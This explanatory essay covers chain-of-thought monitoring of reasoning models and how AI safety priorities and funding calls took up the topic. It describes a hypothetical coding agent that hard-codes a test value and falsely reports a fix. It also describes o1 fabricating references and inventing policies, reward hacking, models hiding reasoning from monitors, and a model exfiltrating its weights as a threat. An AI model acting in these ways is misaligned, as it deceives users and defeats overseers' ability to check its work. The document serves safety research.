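# Chain-of-thought monitorability and the timing of AI safety research priorities

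## Chain-of-thought monitoring and how research priorities are written

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing an AI system by reading the text it writes while it works. Given a hard problem, a language model often writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or takes an action. People and other models can read these steps. In September 2024 companies began to release models trained to reason this way at length. By July 2025 researchers from several competing laboratories had signed a joint position paper in favour of monitoring this reasoning and keeping it monitorable.

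Chain-of-thought monitoring has risen quickly as a research topic. In AI safety, international reports written by many experts and the topic lists that funders publish when they invite proposals set out which topics should come first. People disagree about whether those documents included chain-of-thought monitoring early enough. The disagreement is partly about how the technique works and partly about how long such documents take to write.

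### Prompted and trained reasoning

The practice began with prompting, when researchers found in 2021 and 2022 that language models do better on many problems if asked to think out loud first. In the joint position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note that, as a useful side effect, more of the computation that matters then happens in ordinary language. They also note a weakness in prompted reasoning, which is that developers train chat models to produce text that looks helpful and harmless, and the reasoning is under the same pressure to look good.

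A reasoning model learns to write out a chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Outcome-based training scores only the final result, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Training then changes the reasoning only so far as the reasoning helps or hurts the result, which is also how it changes the numerical activations inside the network. So the chain of thought can contain things that would lower the score if they appeared in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave.

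Process supervision rewards or penalises the reasoning steps themselves. A developer might use it for ordinary reasons, such as making the reasoning shorter or keeping out offensive language. But the reasoning then has to satisfy a grader as well as help with the answer, so it may become a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. Both the Forum and Korbak and colleagues allow for exceptions, because process supervision might also teach a model to reason more safely, which could justify some loss of visibility.

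Outcome-based training removes only the direct pressure on the reasoning. The same network weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can also shape its reasoning. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence how they judge the answer, and an automated grader built on their ratings will pass on that preference even if it is never given a chain of thought. A developer who uses a monitor to find and fix exploitable training tasks may also, over several training runs, end up favouring models whose reasoning the monitor does not catch.

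### What a monitor does

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a faulty function for converting dates and asks it to make all the tests pass. One test, for 29 February 2024, keeps failing. After a few attempts, the agent writes in its chain of thought that a general fix is difficult, that the test checks only this date, and that it could add a line returning the expected value for that date. It adds the line, the test passes, and the agent reports in its closing message that it has fixed the leap-year bug.

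This attempt would get full marks if it were scored only on passing tests, and its closing message doesn't reveal the problem. A careful reviewer might spot the extra line of code, or might mistake it for normal handling of an awkward date, especially in a change several hundred lines long. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning along with other relevant information and flags signs of misbehaviour. In this case, the plan is written explicitly in the reasoning. If the monitor flags it, the developer can block the change, substitute a safer action or have someone look more closely.

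All this depends on the agent writing down its plan, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might. One is propensity, meaning that the model tends to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to. Special-casing a single date is easy enough that a capable model could probably do it without writing out its reasoning, so the monitor in the example relies on this tendency.

The other reason is necessity, which comes from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the network passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as text and then reads the text back in. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to pass through the chain of thought,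 which serves as working memory. On this argument, an agent planning a long and careful sabotage of the company's software would have to put some of the planning into text.

The argument guarantees only that some reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part may be missing, and readers may not understand the part that appears. Researchers use the term "encoded reasoning" for reasoning that the model needs and writes in a form readers cannot understand. Some harmful actions may also require little reasoning.

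### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought represents the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the chain of thought to detect or predict a model's misbehaviour. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ, as in the case of the coding agent.

Suppose that a comment in the code, "must ship today", tipped the agent towards its shortcut, and that the chain of thought never mentions the comment. The account is then incomplete and, by a strict standard, unfaithful. The monitor still catches the special case, because the chain of thought states the plan. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that developers need the text to hold enough information to monitor the model, which is a much lower bar than holding all of it. METR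 suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

A chain of thought can also be faithful without being monitorable. An agent might accurately record everything that influenced it, but a weak monitor might miss this record in the middle of forty pages of dense code analysis. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its definitions. A behaviour is monitorable only relative to a class of monitors, and a monitor in that class must detect it more accurately than a simple baseline does on held-out cases. For a reasoning step to be faithful, the network's activations must encode its content, and that encoding must help to cause the output. Checking faithfulness therefore requires access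 to the inside of the model, which a monitor does not need.

Other researchers measure faithfulness using only a model's outputs. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer an altered version of the question. It predicts once without the first model's chain of thought and once with it, and a faithful chain of thought should improve the prediction. To measure monitorability, the researchers introduce something that changes the model's answer, then check whether a monitor reading only the chain of thought can detect the influence.

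To apply the faithfulness test to the coding agent, a researcher might ask what it would do if the failing test were for some other date. For the monitorability test, the researcher might plant the "must ship today" comment and check whether a monitor can tell that the comment influenced the agent. The monitor would fail here, although it would catch the special-casing from the same text. A monitorability score therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviour it refers to.

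*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two more basic properties. Legibility is whether a human reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its final output. A chain of thought can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage, for example if it is in a language other than the user's.

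### How experts write a consensus document

Working out which training choices spoil a chain of thought, or how to build a better monitor, takes money and researchers. Published priorities are supposed to help direct both. The organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI wrote in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the field needs wide agreement on which technical safety topics are worth pursuing, and on their order of priority, so that research effort achieves more. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hope that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* can "inform research funding". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mainly summarises evidence for policymakers and recommends no policies, but it also identifies gaps in the evidence to guide future research.

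These are consensus documents, reports in which many experts jointly state what is known or which research should come first. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) outlines how the first Singapore Consensus was made. A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft based on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other attempts to rank or classify safety research, from companies, government bodies and academics. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025. The draft went through several rounds of changes after written and in-person comments. The web page for the finished document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025), is dated 8 May.

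Publication came only twelve days after the meeting, but some of the source material was already months old. Newer material could be added mainly through the comments, and even there the writers were looking for points of broad agreement. An important topic can lack that agreement when only a few specialists have started to take it seriously.

The organisers call the Consensus a living document and continue to invite views on it after publication, but the second edition still followed the same sequence of draft, meeting and comments. The meeting took place in May 2026, and *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presents it as an update "one year on". The second edition came out in July 2026, about fourteen months after the first. The consensus cycle is the wait between one edition and the next, usually about a year.

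The International AI Safety Report has more layers of review. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first edition. Under them, a Chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. An advisory panel of experts nominated by governments should meet at least twice to comment on drafts, and then sees a near-final version. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts before a consolidated draft went to the panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society.

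The *International AI Safety Report* needs a closing date because it is checked so extensively. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the report appeared in January 2025. In between, OpenAI released early results for a new model, o3, which scored well above earlier models on several hard tests. In a Chair's note at the front of the report, Bengio (2025) warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. The second edition drew on evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. A result from mid-December 2024 therefore could not appear in the main text until the second edition, about fourteen months later.

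Two shorter "key updates" came out between the editions to try to shorten that wait. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, appeared in October and covered capabilities. The *Second key update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. To be included, a new topic therefore also had to fit an update's set theme.

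### How a funder runs a call

A funding call is a funder's public request for research proposals, and it starts from a list of topics the funder wants to support. In early 2025, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy issued a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, backed by roughly $40 million. Its staff worked with their technical advisors to draw up a list of 21 research areas, marking their favourites with a star and areas where they would set a high bar with a dagger. They said that the list leaned towards subjects their own evaluators knew and that their priorities would probably change. Work outside the 21 areas could still be funded, but applications within them had priority.

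Applicants then sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. Invited applicants had a recommended six weeks to write a full proposal, and a decision would take roughly two more months. Someone who used all the recommended time would therefore get a decision about four months after sending the expression of interest. A single project typically runs for six months to two years, so a funded applicant would typically finish about 10 to 28 months after sending it.

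The Alignment Project, a programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), opened on 30 July 2025 with a published list of priority research areas, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Expressions of interest were due by 10 September. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with an assigned expert before the full application was due on 15 October. Reviewers scored proposals partly on relevance, and UK AISI particularly welcomed those that matched its priority areas. It planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November.

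The programme received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the public announcement to 20 February 2026. This was almost seven months after the launch, and by then the programme had a total of £27 million. Results will come later, as each team's final report is due at the end of its project.

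A call therefore closes in stages. The funder's priorities are effectively fixed on the day it publishes the list. Applicants can respond to new work for some weeks longer, until their own deadline, and may well learn of it before the funder does. Once the funder has made its awards, a new topic can be funded only if a team changes its plans or another call opens. Another call may not come soon. At the time of the awards, UK AISI expected to take applications for a second round in the summer of 2026, but it later stated on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants would follow.

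## From the first reasoning models to the joint position paper, 2024 to 2025

The idea of overseeing language models through their written reasoning is about two years older than the first reasoning model. On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham, a machine learning engineer who had moved into AI safety, posted the research proposal *Externalized reasoning oversight*. Prompting models to work step by step had just produced record results on logic and mathematics problems, and Lanham wanted to use the same steps for oversight. A developer would have the model write out its reasoning, scan the text for signs of deception or power-seeking, and stop the model's action if any appeared.

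Monitoring a model through its written reasoning required tests of whether that reasoning determined the answer, models that could pass those tests, and tools to read the reasoning. Lanham was working mainly on the tests, and thought those available in 2022 were far from foolproof. One suggestion was to build models with fewer layers, which could do less reasoning internally and would have to do more of it in text. One reader objected that training a model on whether its conclusions were correct might make its reasoning drift away from ordinary language, since that training would not reward plain English. This concern was hypothetical in 2022, because the reasoning under discussion came from prompting rather than from such training.

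Lanham, by then at Anthropic, posted again on 18 July 2023, about measuring and improving the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning. One test from that period was to alter a chain of thought and see whether the final answer changed. If it rarely did, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer. Other researchers found that year that models sometimes left real influences out of their explanations. All of this work came before any company had trained a model to reason at length.

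### o1 and its hidden reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on AIME, a qualifying exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and reported that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. These results gave other companies a reason to copy the method.

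In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought, if faithful and legible, would let the company "read the mind" of the model, and that it might one day check the reasoning for signs of manipulating the user. For that to work, OpenAI said, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. It also did not want to show users the unedited reasoning, so they got a model-written summary instead.

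OpenAI openly listed user experience and competitive advantage, alongside the option of monitoring, as reasons for hiding the text. A competitor could have learned a lot from o1's raw reasoning. Earlier in the announcement, OpenAI described integrating its behaviour policies into the chain of thought and teaching the model to reason about its safety rules, which it credited with making o1-preview harder to trick into harmful answers. It did not explain how this fitted with leaving the reasoning free of policy training, and outsiders could not check because the reasoning was hidden.

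OpenAI (2024) had already made a first attempt at monitoring, which it described in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model). The company noted that it had previously had access to a model's internal processing only as activations, "large blocks of illegible numbers" from which researchers could extract simple concepts at best. Chains of thought were much easier to read, so OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to check both the reasoning and the final answers of o1-preview for deception, which it defined as knowingly giving a user false information, or leaving out something important so that the user would form a false belief.

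The monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive examples. OpenAI then ran it on 102,443 responses to synthetic ChatGPT prompts, and it flagged 811 of them, or 0.79%. Nearly half of the flagged responses, 389, were what the company called intentional hallucinations, where the answer was wrong and the chain of thought contained evidence of that. In one example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. According to the chain of thought, the model could not retrieve web addresses and should therefore "format plausible ones". The answer listed sources that did not exist. Another 183 flagged responses were mistakes with no such evidence, 18 were overconfident answers, and 221 were fairly harmless oddities such as truncated text. OpenAI found no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

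The brownie example makes a good case for the method. Someone who saw only the answer would have to click the links to find out they were fake, and even then could not tell whether the model had made them up knowingly or by mistake. But the experiment had no comparison group. OpenAI did not report how many of the 811 the same monitor would have caught from the answers alone, or how many deceptive responses it missed.

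OpenAI (2024) updated the card on 5 December for the full version of o1. This time the monitor flagged only 180 out of the same number of responses, or 0.17%. That might mean that o1 misled users less often than the preview had, or that less of the evidence appeared in the text. The flag rate is not enough to determine which. In the most common category, which was new and accounted for 91 cases, the model had made up a company policy and withheld information to comply with it.

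In September 2024 OpenAI had already warned that chains of thought "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now", and said it was studying whether further scaling would make this worse and how to improve the "monitorability" of future models. Both the term and the worry were thus in print ten months before the position paper, in a document that anyone following new models had reason to read. The chains of thought themselves were available only inside OpenAI.

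### DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning that anyone could read

That changed on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek (2025) reported that the model performed on a par with o1. The company published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use and offered the model free on its website. Developers who paid to use it through their own software could also retrieve the chain of thought, according to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. *Reasoning Revealed* noted that an earlier preview, limited to 50 messages a day, had already displayed its reasoning steps, unlike o1-preview.

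DeepSeek also published its training method, so outsiders could see what sort of pressure had acted on the reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company first describes a sister model, R1-Zero, which it trained on mathematics, coding and logic with two rewards of equal weight. One was for a correct answer. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm gave each attempt a score relative to the others:

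score = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the correct answer, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This training is outcome-based because the score applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, and no one grades the individual steps.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its reasoning grew longer and included more checking and backtracking. The text also became harder to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the underlying model's training on several languages. A bilingual reader could presumably still follow most of it, so the problem was mild, but it was the kind of drift that Lanham's reader had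 predicted.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek set out to make the reasoning more readable. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. For an English question, a chain with 800 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.8. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. In a later stage of training, the helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, while the harmlessness reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

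These are forms of process supervision, and the second is close to what OpenAI had said it must avoid. If a model loses reward for harmful content in its reasoning, the absence of such content becomes weaker evidence that the model is harmless. OpenAI said it had not trained o1's chain of thought for user preferences or policy compliance, but it hid the text from nearly everyone who might study it. DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning, but had trained it partly for how it looked to readers.

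R1 was still a big improvement for researchers outside the large companies, who could run it on their own computers, read complete chains of thought rather than summaries, and alter the text to see what happened. Access continued to affect what people could study. Later in 2025, a Google DeepMind team tested legibility and coverage for *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The team needed the raw reasoning, so it used Google's own models and three with public weights, including R1.

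### Evidence that reading the reasoning helps

The o1 system card had left open whether monitoring a model's reasoning reveals anything that monitoring its actions does not. In March 2025 Bowen Baker of OpenAI and eight co-authors addressed this in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. Part of the work concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, as the coding agent did with its leap-year test. The monitor was a less capable language model than the one it monitored, and it was given a prompt but no special training. Korbak and colleagues cite this study, among others, for the observations that misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, in words as plain as "Let's hack", and that a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch more misbehavior than one that sees only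 actions.

It matters that a weaker model could do the monitoring, because a developer will usually want to oversee its newest and least understood model with an older one that it has more reason to trust. If only an equally capable model could follow the reasoning, the developer would have little more reason to trust the monitor than the agent.

Baker and co-authors also found that penalising bad thoughts during training could hide them. This gave experimental support to the restraint OpenAI had announced with o1. The easiest way for developers to use a monitor that reliably spots bad intentions is to train against whatever it flags, but doing so may make the monitor unreliable.

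The work also changed what researchers tried to measure. Previously, they had mostly asked whether a chain of thought was faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* credits Baker and co-authors with arguing for monitorability instead, which researchers can test without access to the network's internals. In a talk later that year, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability* (Baker, 2025), Baker said that OpenAI had found chain-of-thought monitoring highly effective for catching misbehaviour in both the training and deployment of its frontier models.

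Later measurements have mostly shown that monitoring a model's chain of thought works better than monitoring its actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found this advantage in almost every setting tested. However, in one British test reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), giving a monitor the full reasoning raised the share of violations it missed from 19% to 51%.

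A careful reader could have seen the topic coming by March 2025, when funders were circulating the calls for proposals they had issued in February and March. In July, shortly before the position paper, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Who signed the position paper

The position paper came out on 15 July 2025, ten months and three days after the release of o1-preview (Crouse, 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). The first authors were Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The senior authors were Baker, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, so each of the three best-known Western laboratories had a senior author on the paper.

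The title page lists 41 authors. Just over half worked at three companies, with eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Six more were from the UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Amazon had one each, and most of the rest came from smaller AI companies and non-profit research groups. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was an author, as were Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI. Four other people endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic.

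Five of the nine people who wrote the March study signed the position paper. Among the signatories, Baker, Schulman and Sutskever had worked on *Let's verify step by step*, a 2023 paper on process supervision, and Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute had co-written a similar one in 2022. They knew firsthand why rewarding reasoning steps is attractive, which makes their support for a paper warning about its drawbacks more interesting.

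The paper also had direct links to the bodies that set priorities. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped to write the Singapore Consensus, was an author. The UK institute, which had six authors on the paper, opened the Alignment Project fifteen days later. People who could influence consensus documents and funding calls therefore knew about the topic by July 2025 at the latest, and probably well before, since 41 authors need time to agree on a paper.

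According to a note on the first page, the paper represents the views of its individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions, so the signatures committed no company to anything. Press coverage tended to blur this distinction and to sound more alarmed than the paper. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn…*, described 40 researchers "sounding the alarm". The position paper's subtitle calls monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity", and the paper gives about as much space to explaining the opportunity as to how it might disappear.

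### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues base their strongest argument on the point that information in a Transformer can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through written text. Attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, but it never carries a result back to an earlier layer.

This limits how many steps can depend on one another. In a network with L layers, a chain of dependent steps can be at most about L long if it never passes through a written token. If the model writes N tokens, the limit rises to about N × L. For a network of 100 layers, the limit would be about 100 steps without written tokens and about 200,000 with a 2,000-token chain of thought. Theoretical work confirms that writing out intermediate steps makes a Transformer strictly more powerful.

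The limit applies to sequential steps. A network can do an enormous amount of work in parallel within each layer, and 100 sequential steps are enough for many tasks. The argument therefore helps with safety only if the most dangerous behaviour requires long sequences of steps. The authors think that much of it does. Their examples are a sophisticated cyberattack and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer undetected. Both would require planning, adjusting to setbacks and avoiding detection, which need somewhere to store intermediate results. The authors leave open whether all of the most serious harms are like this. They expect more exceptions as people give AI systems more high-stakes work, where a single bad action might do great damage with little planning.

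The joint position paper sums up its position as the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the network's design, but the second is an observation about current models, since nothing in the architecture rules out encoded reasoning. The paper attributes this readability to pretraining, because a model that has learned from a huge amount of human writing tends to use words the way people do.

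In the November talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called it luck that capable agents were built from language models, and said this had been far from certain in advance. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected such agents to come from networks trained to reason entirely in high-dimensional vectors, which would have left overseers with only behaviour to monitor.

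The evidence for propensity, the habit of thinking out loud even on easier tasks, comes from experience. Korbak said that models told to keep some piece of information out of their chain of thought often fail, though a project to find out how widely this holds was still under way. The position paper also lists ways researchers were already benefiting from the habit. Besides catching misbehaviour, they had seen models write about pursuing goals that people would disapprove of while appearing to have good ones, sometimes before any harmful action. They had also used the reasoning to find faults in their own tests, such as a bug in the software around the model, a memorised answer, or a model remarking that the situation looked like a test.

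Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of this success comes from models needing to reason in writing (necessity) and how much from their tendency to do so (propensity). If a future model has an incentive not to write out its reasoning, for instance because training penalises long chains of thought, the propensity may fade while the necessity remains. Successful catches on easy tasks would then be weak evidence of how well monitoring will work on dangerous ones. Failures on easy tasks are weak evidence too, which is why Korbak thinks researchers overstate the case against faithfulness when they test it on questions a model can answer without writing anything down.

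### Four ways to lose it

The position paper describes four developments that could make chains of thought less useful to a monitor. The first is more reinforcement learning. Before reasoning models, language models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or answers that people had judged, and both favour readable language. Outcome-based training lacks this pressure towards readability. Korbak and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2022 in which language models rewarded only for results drifted away from legible English, and they worry that much longer training runs could do the same to chains of thought. By November, Korbak was reporting that models already used some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that it was unclear how much this hindered monitoring.

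The second danger is direct supervision of the reasoning, which companies have the most control over because they can decide not to do it. R1 shows how the first danger can lead to this one. When DeepSeek saw the model's reasoning drift, it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This is probably about as harmless as process supervision gets, and it does help human readers. But if a developer responds to every loss of readability this way, the reasoning will look clear because training rewarded clarity, and it will be harder to know what else that training has removed.

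The third danger is indirect pressure on the reasoning, which can come through shared network weights, human raters who see the reasoning, or repeated repairs to training tasks. A company might promise never to train on chains of thought, keep the promise, and still lose some monitorability this way. The paper does not estimate how large the effect is, and in 2025 nobody had good measurements of it.

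The last of the four risks to monitorability is new architectures. The argument from necessity assumes that a model can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing text, and researchers had begun to build models without this restriction. The position paper cites two papers, from December 2024 and February 2025, that describe models that reason in continuous vectors for many steps without writing anything. If such a model matched the best Transformers, it might not need to put any of its thoughts into words, and the argument would no longer apply to it. Korbak called this probably the most worrying of the four risks. It would also be the hardest to reverse, because a company that had moved its products to a better architecture could not restore the old visibility by changing a reward.

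The four differ in how much warning they would give. Drift and training pressure would probably reduce monitorability gradually, so someone measuring it regularly could notice and respond. A company decides to change architecture at a particular moment, perhaps in private and for commercial reasons. Anyone who wants monitorability to count in that decision has to make the case beforehand, so the subject has more of a deadline than most topics in AI safety.

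### What the authors wanted researchers to find out

Korbak and colleagues describe the understanding of monitorability as "still in its infancy" and set out a list of open questions. Most of them come back to measurement. Existing tests of faithfulness, they say, do not separate necessity from propensity and mostly use simple question-answering, which is a long way from an agent working for hours on someone's computer. They suggest several kinds of replacement:

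- Have another language model rate how clear and coherent an agent's chains of thought are.
- Measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. A rising score here would mean that fewer tasks force the reasoning into view.
- Change parts of the reasoning and see whether the output changes, or compare the words that a monitor treats as important with those that matter according to tools for inspecting the network's internals.
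- Set up realistic tasks in which an agent might misbehave, and count how often the monitor catches it.

The last is the most direct but also the most laborious. Each of the others leaves something out. A chain of thought can be clear and still omit a crucial step.

Even a good score would not show how much monitorability is enough. The joint position paper notes that accuracy alone cannot settle this, because it depends on what happens after a monitor flags an action. A monitor that raises many false alarms is useless if an engineer has to investigate each one, but adequate if the system can discard the flagged action and have the model try again. Most of the risk may lie in cases where a person or a misaligned model is trying to get past the monitor, so an average over ordinary use could be badly misleading. The paper suggests testing monitors against a team whose job is to defeat them.

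*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also asks what kinds and amounts of training pressure a chain of thought can take before it degrades. The March study had shown that there was a problem, but not where the safe limits were. The paper also asks whether models can obscure their reasoning on purpose, perhaps after learning that someone is monitoring it, and whether a new hybrid architecture might do some of its reasoning in vectors and still write down enough to be useful.

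Most earlier work had used a weaker language model with a simple prompt as the monitor, which left plenty of room for improvement. The position paper proposes monitors that reason at length before giving a verdict, monitors that can question the agent, and monitors trained against an agent that is trying to hide something.

An academic group with a modest budget could start on much of this work using R1 and other open models. However, studying how monitorability changes over a very large training run requires intermediate versions of a frontier model and details of how its developer trained it. Funding calls could pay for the first kind of work, but the authors had to appeal to the companies for the second.

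### Three requests to developers

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" asks frontier developers and the wider research community to develop evaluations of monitorability and converge on standard ones. It also asks developers to publish the results in their system cards, with the methods and limitations, and to repeat the tests periodically. A company may stop if the evaluations demonstrably lack safety value for its purposes. Finally, the paper asks developers to use the scores, alongside their other tests of capability and safety, when they decide whether to train or deploy a model.

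The paper gives three examples of how the third request might work. A company considering an architecture without readable reasoning could weigh whether to proceed and, if it deploys the model, explain its decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, a company could go back to an earlier version of the model. A company could also accept a small loss of monitorability from process supervision that makes a model much safer, so the request does not forbid all direct training on the chain of thought.

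The three requests are mild. They include no minimum score, no deadline and no outside body to check the results. A company could comply with all of them and still deploy a model whose reasoning nobody can read, as long as it had considered the matter and written it down. That is probably partly why employees of so many competitors could sign. Asking for more was also hard in July 2025, when there was no accepted test to base a threshold on. By November, Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI, could say that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing monitorability.

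Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the full chain of thought, as R1 did and o1 did not. Showing it would let many more people notice and report problems. But it would also give companies a legal and reputational interest in how the reasoning looks, and so a strong temptation to train it to look safe.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring "only as an addition to existing safety research directions and not as a replacement", partly because of limitations discussed in the paper. It describes monitoring as one of several layers of oversight, which ideally would fail in different circumstances. It singles out interpretability research, which tries to read a network's internal activations, as promising but still in need of breakthroughs before it is practical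 for oversight.

A company that can hire more people can follow this advice more easily than a funder with a fixed budget or a committee ranking topics. If a funder adds a topic to a call for proposals without adding money, less is left for the other topics. The position paper argued that monitorability deserved more attention soon, but left how much to the people who set priorities. It did not name a sum, identify which existing work might receive less support, or rank monitorability against other topics.

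## The view that funders and consensus writers acted in time

Before the position paper appeared in July 2025, two philanthropic funders had invited proposals on the chains of thought of reasoning models, and the first Singapore Consensus had given the subject a paragraph. One can argue from this that the people who set priorities did their job. They noticed a new kind of model within months, saw how it could help overseers and how that help might be lost, and directed researchers to the subject before employees of the leading laboratories made their joint appeal.

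Nobody seems to have defended this view explicitly, so it is a reconstruction from the texts and their dates. How strong it looks depends on whether taking up a topic means naming it, ranking it above others or funding it. In this period, only Open Philanthropy clearly did all three.

### Lists from before the calls of 2025

A funder listed chain-of-thought faithfulness as a research topic nine months before the first reasoning model came out. On 14 December 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) announced $10 million in grants from OpenAI, where Aschenbrenner then worked, for research on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned and safe. OpenAI's partner in the programme was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences.

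OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* described three research directions, with a question or two for applicants on each: whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor, how to understand a model's internals, and how AI systems can help people check the work of other AI systems. A last bullet point covered "many other research directions" and listed chain-of-thought faithfulness as an example, between honesty and adversarial robustness. An academic group could therefore have applied for $100,000 to $2 million to study whether models' written reasoning was faithful, at a time when that reasoning came only from prompting. But OpenAI gave applicants no reason to choose this topic over the others on the list.

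In January 2025 Anthropic's Alignment Science team went further. For Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, team members wrote up open problems that they thought were important, and chain-of-thought faithfulness got a section of its own. They called it important but underexplored, and Anthropic followed this with specific questions:

- How does faithfulness vary between kinds of task, and if a chain of thought greatly improves a model's performance, does that make it likely to be faithful?
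- Does a model explain itself more or less faithfully after someone tells it that a monitor is reading?
- How can automatic tests for unfaithful reasoning become cheaper and miss fewer cases?

Korbak and colleagues discussed much of this six months later. The first question is relevant to their argument from necessity, and they asked a version of the second.

However, Anthropic offered no money or other support for the work, and described its list as a "tasting menu". It also treated faithfulness and monitoring as separate topics. In the section on AI control (using outside safeguards to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to), Anthropic proposed monitors that read a model's inputs and outputs, or its internal activations, but did not mention monitors that read the chain of thought.

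### An advantage that overseers might lose

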